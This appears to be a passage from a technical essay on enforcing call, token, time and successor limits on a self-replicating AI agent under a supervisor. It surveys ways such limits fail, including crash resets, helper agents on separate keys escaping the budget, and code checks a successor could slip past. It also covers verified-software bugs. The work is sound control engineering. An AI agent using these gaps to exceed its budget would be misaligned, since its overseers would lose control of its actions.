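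A restart can undo a limit without anyone editing it. If the supervisor keeps the number of successors left in memory, a crash during the last version's trial resets it to five. The chain can then make another 5 × 330 = 1,650 calls, bringing the total to 72 million tokens and 120 hours. After a second crash, the total can reach 105 million tokens, which also exceeds the token budget. A crash that resets only the count for the current task is much less serious because it adds at most 30 calls, or one hour. The supervisor should also store the time at which the run must end, because a timer that restarts with the program would allow another 72 hours.

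### Work outside the count of calls

The certificate assumes that tools and tests take no time. The seven spare hours allow about 13 seconds of tool use for each of the 1,950 calls, or slightly less once the owner sets aside five minutes for a safe stop. If tools may run for a minute after each call, the total rises to 97.5 hours, and only three successors fit (1,290 calls and 64.5 hours). Without a time limit on tools, one hung test can use up all the remaining time.

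Checks also need a time limit. The harness that Bhardwaj and colleagues built never cuts a check short, because an interrupted check gives no verdict, so a run can last for its declared time plus the time limit of one check. In the released version, those two limits are equal, which means a run may take twice as long as declared. An owner who copied this arrangement would have to allow 144 hours instead of 72.

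Work that the agent starts elsewhere can add much more. If each of the 1,950 calls starts a helper agent with its own limit of 30 calls, the total is 1,950 + 1,950 × 30 = 60,450 calls and about 1.2 billion tokens. A gateway that counts the helpers' tokens against the same budget stops the run at 100 million tokens, but a helper that uses a different key is not subject to that limit.

Helpers that share a budget can also exceed it if two of them read the remaining balance before either subtracts its share, because each then uses tokens that the other has already taken. Khan reproduced this fault in a Python program, which exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. When only one helper could access the counter at a time, the helpers stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. A reader who finds a shared counter in the code should therefore also check that the code tests the balance and subtracts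 from it in one step.

The limit of 20,000 tokens per call depends partly on the provider. Khan points out that some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the customer pays for but the cap on the reply doesn't cover. In six of the 110 reports, the software silently dropped settings meant for the provider, and a cap dropped this way would have no effect. The run stays within 100 million tokens if calls average no more than 51,282 tokens with five successors, or 23,474 with 12, so a shorter chain also leaves more room for calls to exceed the 20,000-token limit.

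The last omission is the time people take to approve successors. If the owner takes eight hours to approve each of the five, the total grows from 65 to 105 hours. If the clock runs during approvals, the spare time allows at most 84 minutes for each, assuming tools take no time. If the clock pauses, the 72-hour limit covers only the machine's work, and the run has no guaranteed end date.

### Limits that nothing enforced

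Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether their harness kept to its limits, using tasks and checks they had mostly written themselves. In nine runs, a simple program repaired one faulty record per attempt, with a limit of ten attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction every time. With four faulty records, the program made four attempts, and with 16 it stopped at ten. Four more runs tested a rule that stops a worker after three attempts without progress, and these also matched the predictions.

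The repair program behaved the same way every time, so these runs tested only the harness's counting, not how well AI agents work. When a run reached the limit of ten attempts, the harness wrote an eleventh log entry to record the halt. An auditor who counted log entries instead of attempts would have wrongly concluded that the limit had failed.

Other limits did fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in which they had declared a limit where an owner could read it, but nothing enforced it. One was the time limit in all 69 of their task definitions. The harness checked it only before each attempt, so nothing stopped an attempt that was already running. A task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

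Because this limit never took effect during an attempt, nobody had noticed that its values were unrealistic. In 65 of the 69 definitions, it allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. In timings of real agents, the median attempt took 48.3 seconds and the slowest took 270.6. A quarter of the attempts took about 72 seconds or longer, so a 60-second limit would have cut those off, and a run at the median speed would not have finished a second attempt. The example agent's limit of 120 seconds per call should also be compared with measured times, since even a perfectly enforced limit can be too short for useful work.

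A correct proof did not prevent this kind of mistake. They had proved that their log would reveal tampering, because each entry contained a code computed from the entry before it. For four releases, the software did not write those codes, so the proof did not apply to the actual log.

Their remedy is to ask, for each declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. When they removed the enforcement of the time limit, a test run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds. The example agent's owner can run a similar check with little effort by setting the limits to three calls and one successor, giving the agent a task it cannot complete, and restarting the supervisor halfway through.

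### Halting without working, and checks that pass bad work

One of their runs used all its attempts and halted as the theorem predicted, but the agent had done nothing. The harness had withheld a setting that the agent program needed to start, so the program exited each time with empty output, and the log recorded four failed attempts. A version of the example agent with a faulty connection to the model could go through its whole trial this way and stay well within budget. The supervisor should therefore record evidence that each call reached the model, such as the provider's token count, and treat a version with no successful calls as broken.

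A check can also accept work it should reject. To measure how often this happened, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished files and ran their checks on them. They first tested 171 files that they had emptied, filled with blanks or replaced with filler text, and none passed. But they had already used the same kinds of damage to find and repair faults in the checks, so the result mainly showed that the repairs had worked.

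They then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content. Of 60 files, 14 passed, a false-accept rate of 23.3%. One of the 14 was a data protection agreement with all the required headings and no clauses under them. They had first counted 21 of 67, but seven of the 21 turned out to meet the stated requirement. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 35%.

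This rate applies only to those checks and that kind of damage, so it isn't an estimate of how often the example agent's trial would accept a bad successor. The limit on calls holds either way, because rejected drafts also count toward it.

The certificate would be weaker if one of its lines depended on a check of the successor's code. Suppose the supervisor dropped its own counter and accepted any successor whose loops all have limits. A successor in which the check finds no loops would pass, even if it builds a loop from text while running. One check that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired had the same weakness. It required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category, so an empty ledger passed.

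### Verified systems whose assumptions failed

Independent researchers have found similar gaps around software with much stronger proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found over more than eight months, in three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. None of the bugs were in the protocols at the centre of the proofs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system, and the other five were in the specifications and verification tools.

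Three of the 16 bugs concerned resource limits. In one system, a server that had been offline could ask another for every request it had missed. If it was more than 500,000 requests behind, the other server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that crashed had been generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would use.

Two other bugs in the same system could occur in the example agent's supervisor. The server erased its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. If a temporary error prevented it from opening the saved state, it carried on as if none existed. A supervisor that treated an unreadable count of successors as missing would start again from five. It should safely write the new count before discarding the old one, and stop the run if it cannot read the count.

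The example agent's budget does not limit memory, which even a tiny file can exhaust. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent test of a program that compresses and unpacks files, whose compression code has been proved correct in Lean. More than 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the application code. But a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory, because the part that reads file headers had no proof and did not check the stated size. If the example agent opened such a file on the same machine as its supervisor, both could crash, so the supervisor needs memory that the agent cannot use.

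Proof checkers can fail too. Openwall (2026) reports that in July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean and an independent checker both accepted. The cause was a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks whether a proof is valid. The proved lines of the example agent's certificate need only multiplication and addition, so a reader can check them by hand. A certificate that relies on a long formal proof needs another assumed line, stating that the checker is correct.
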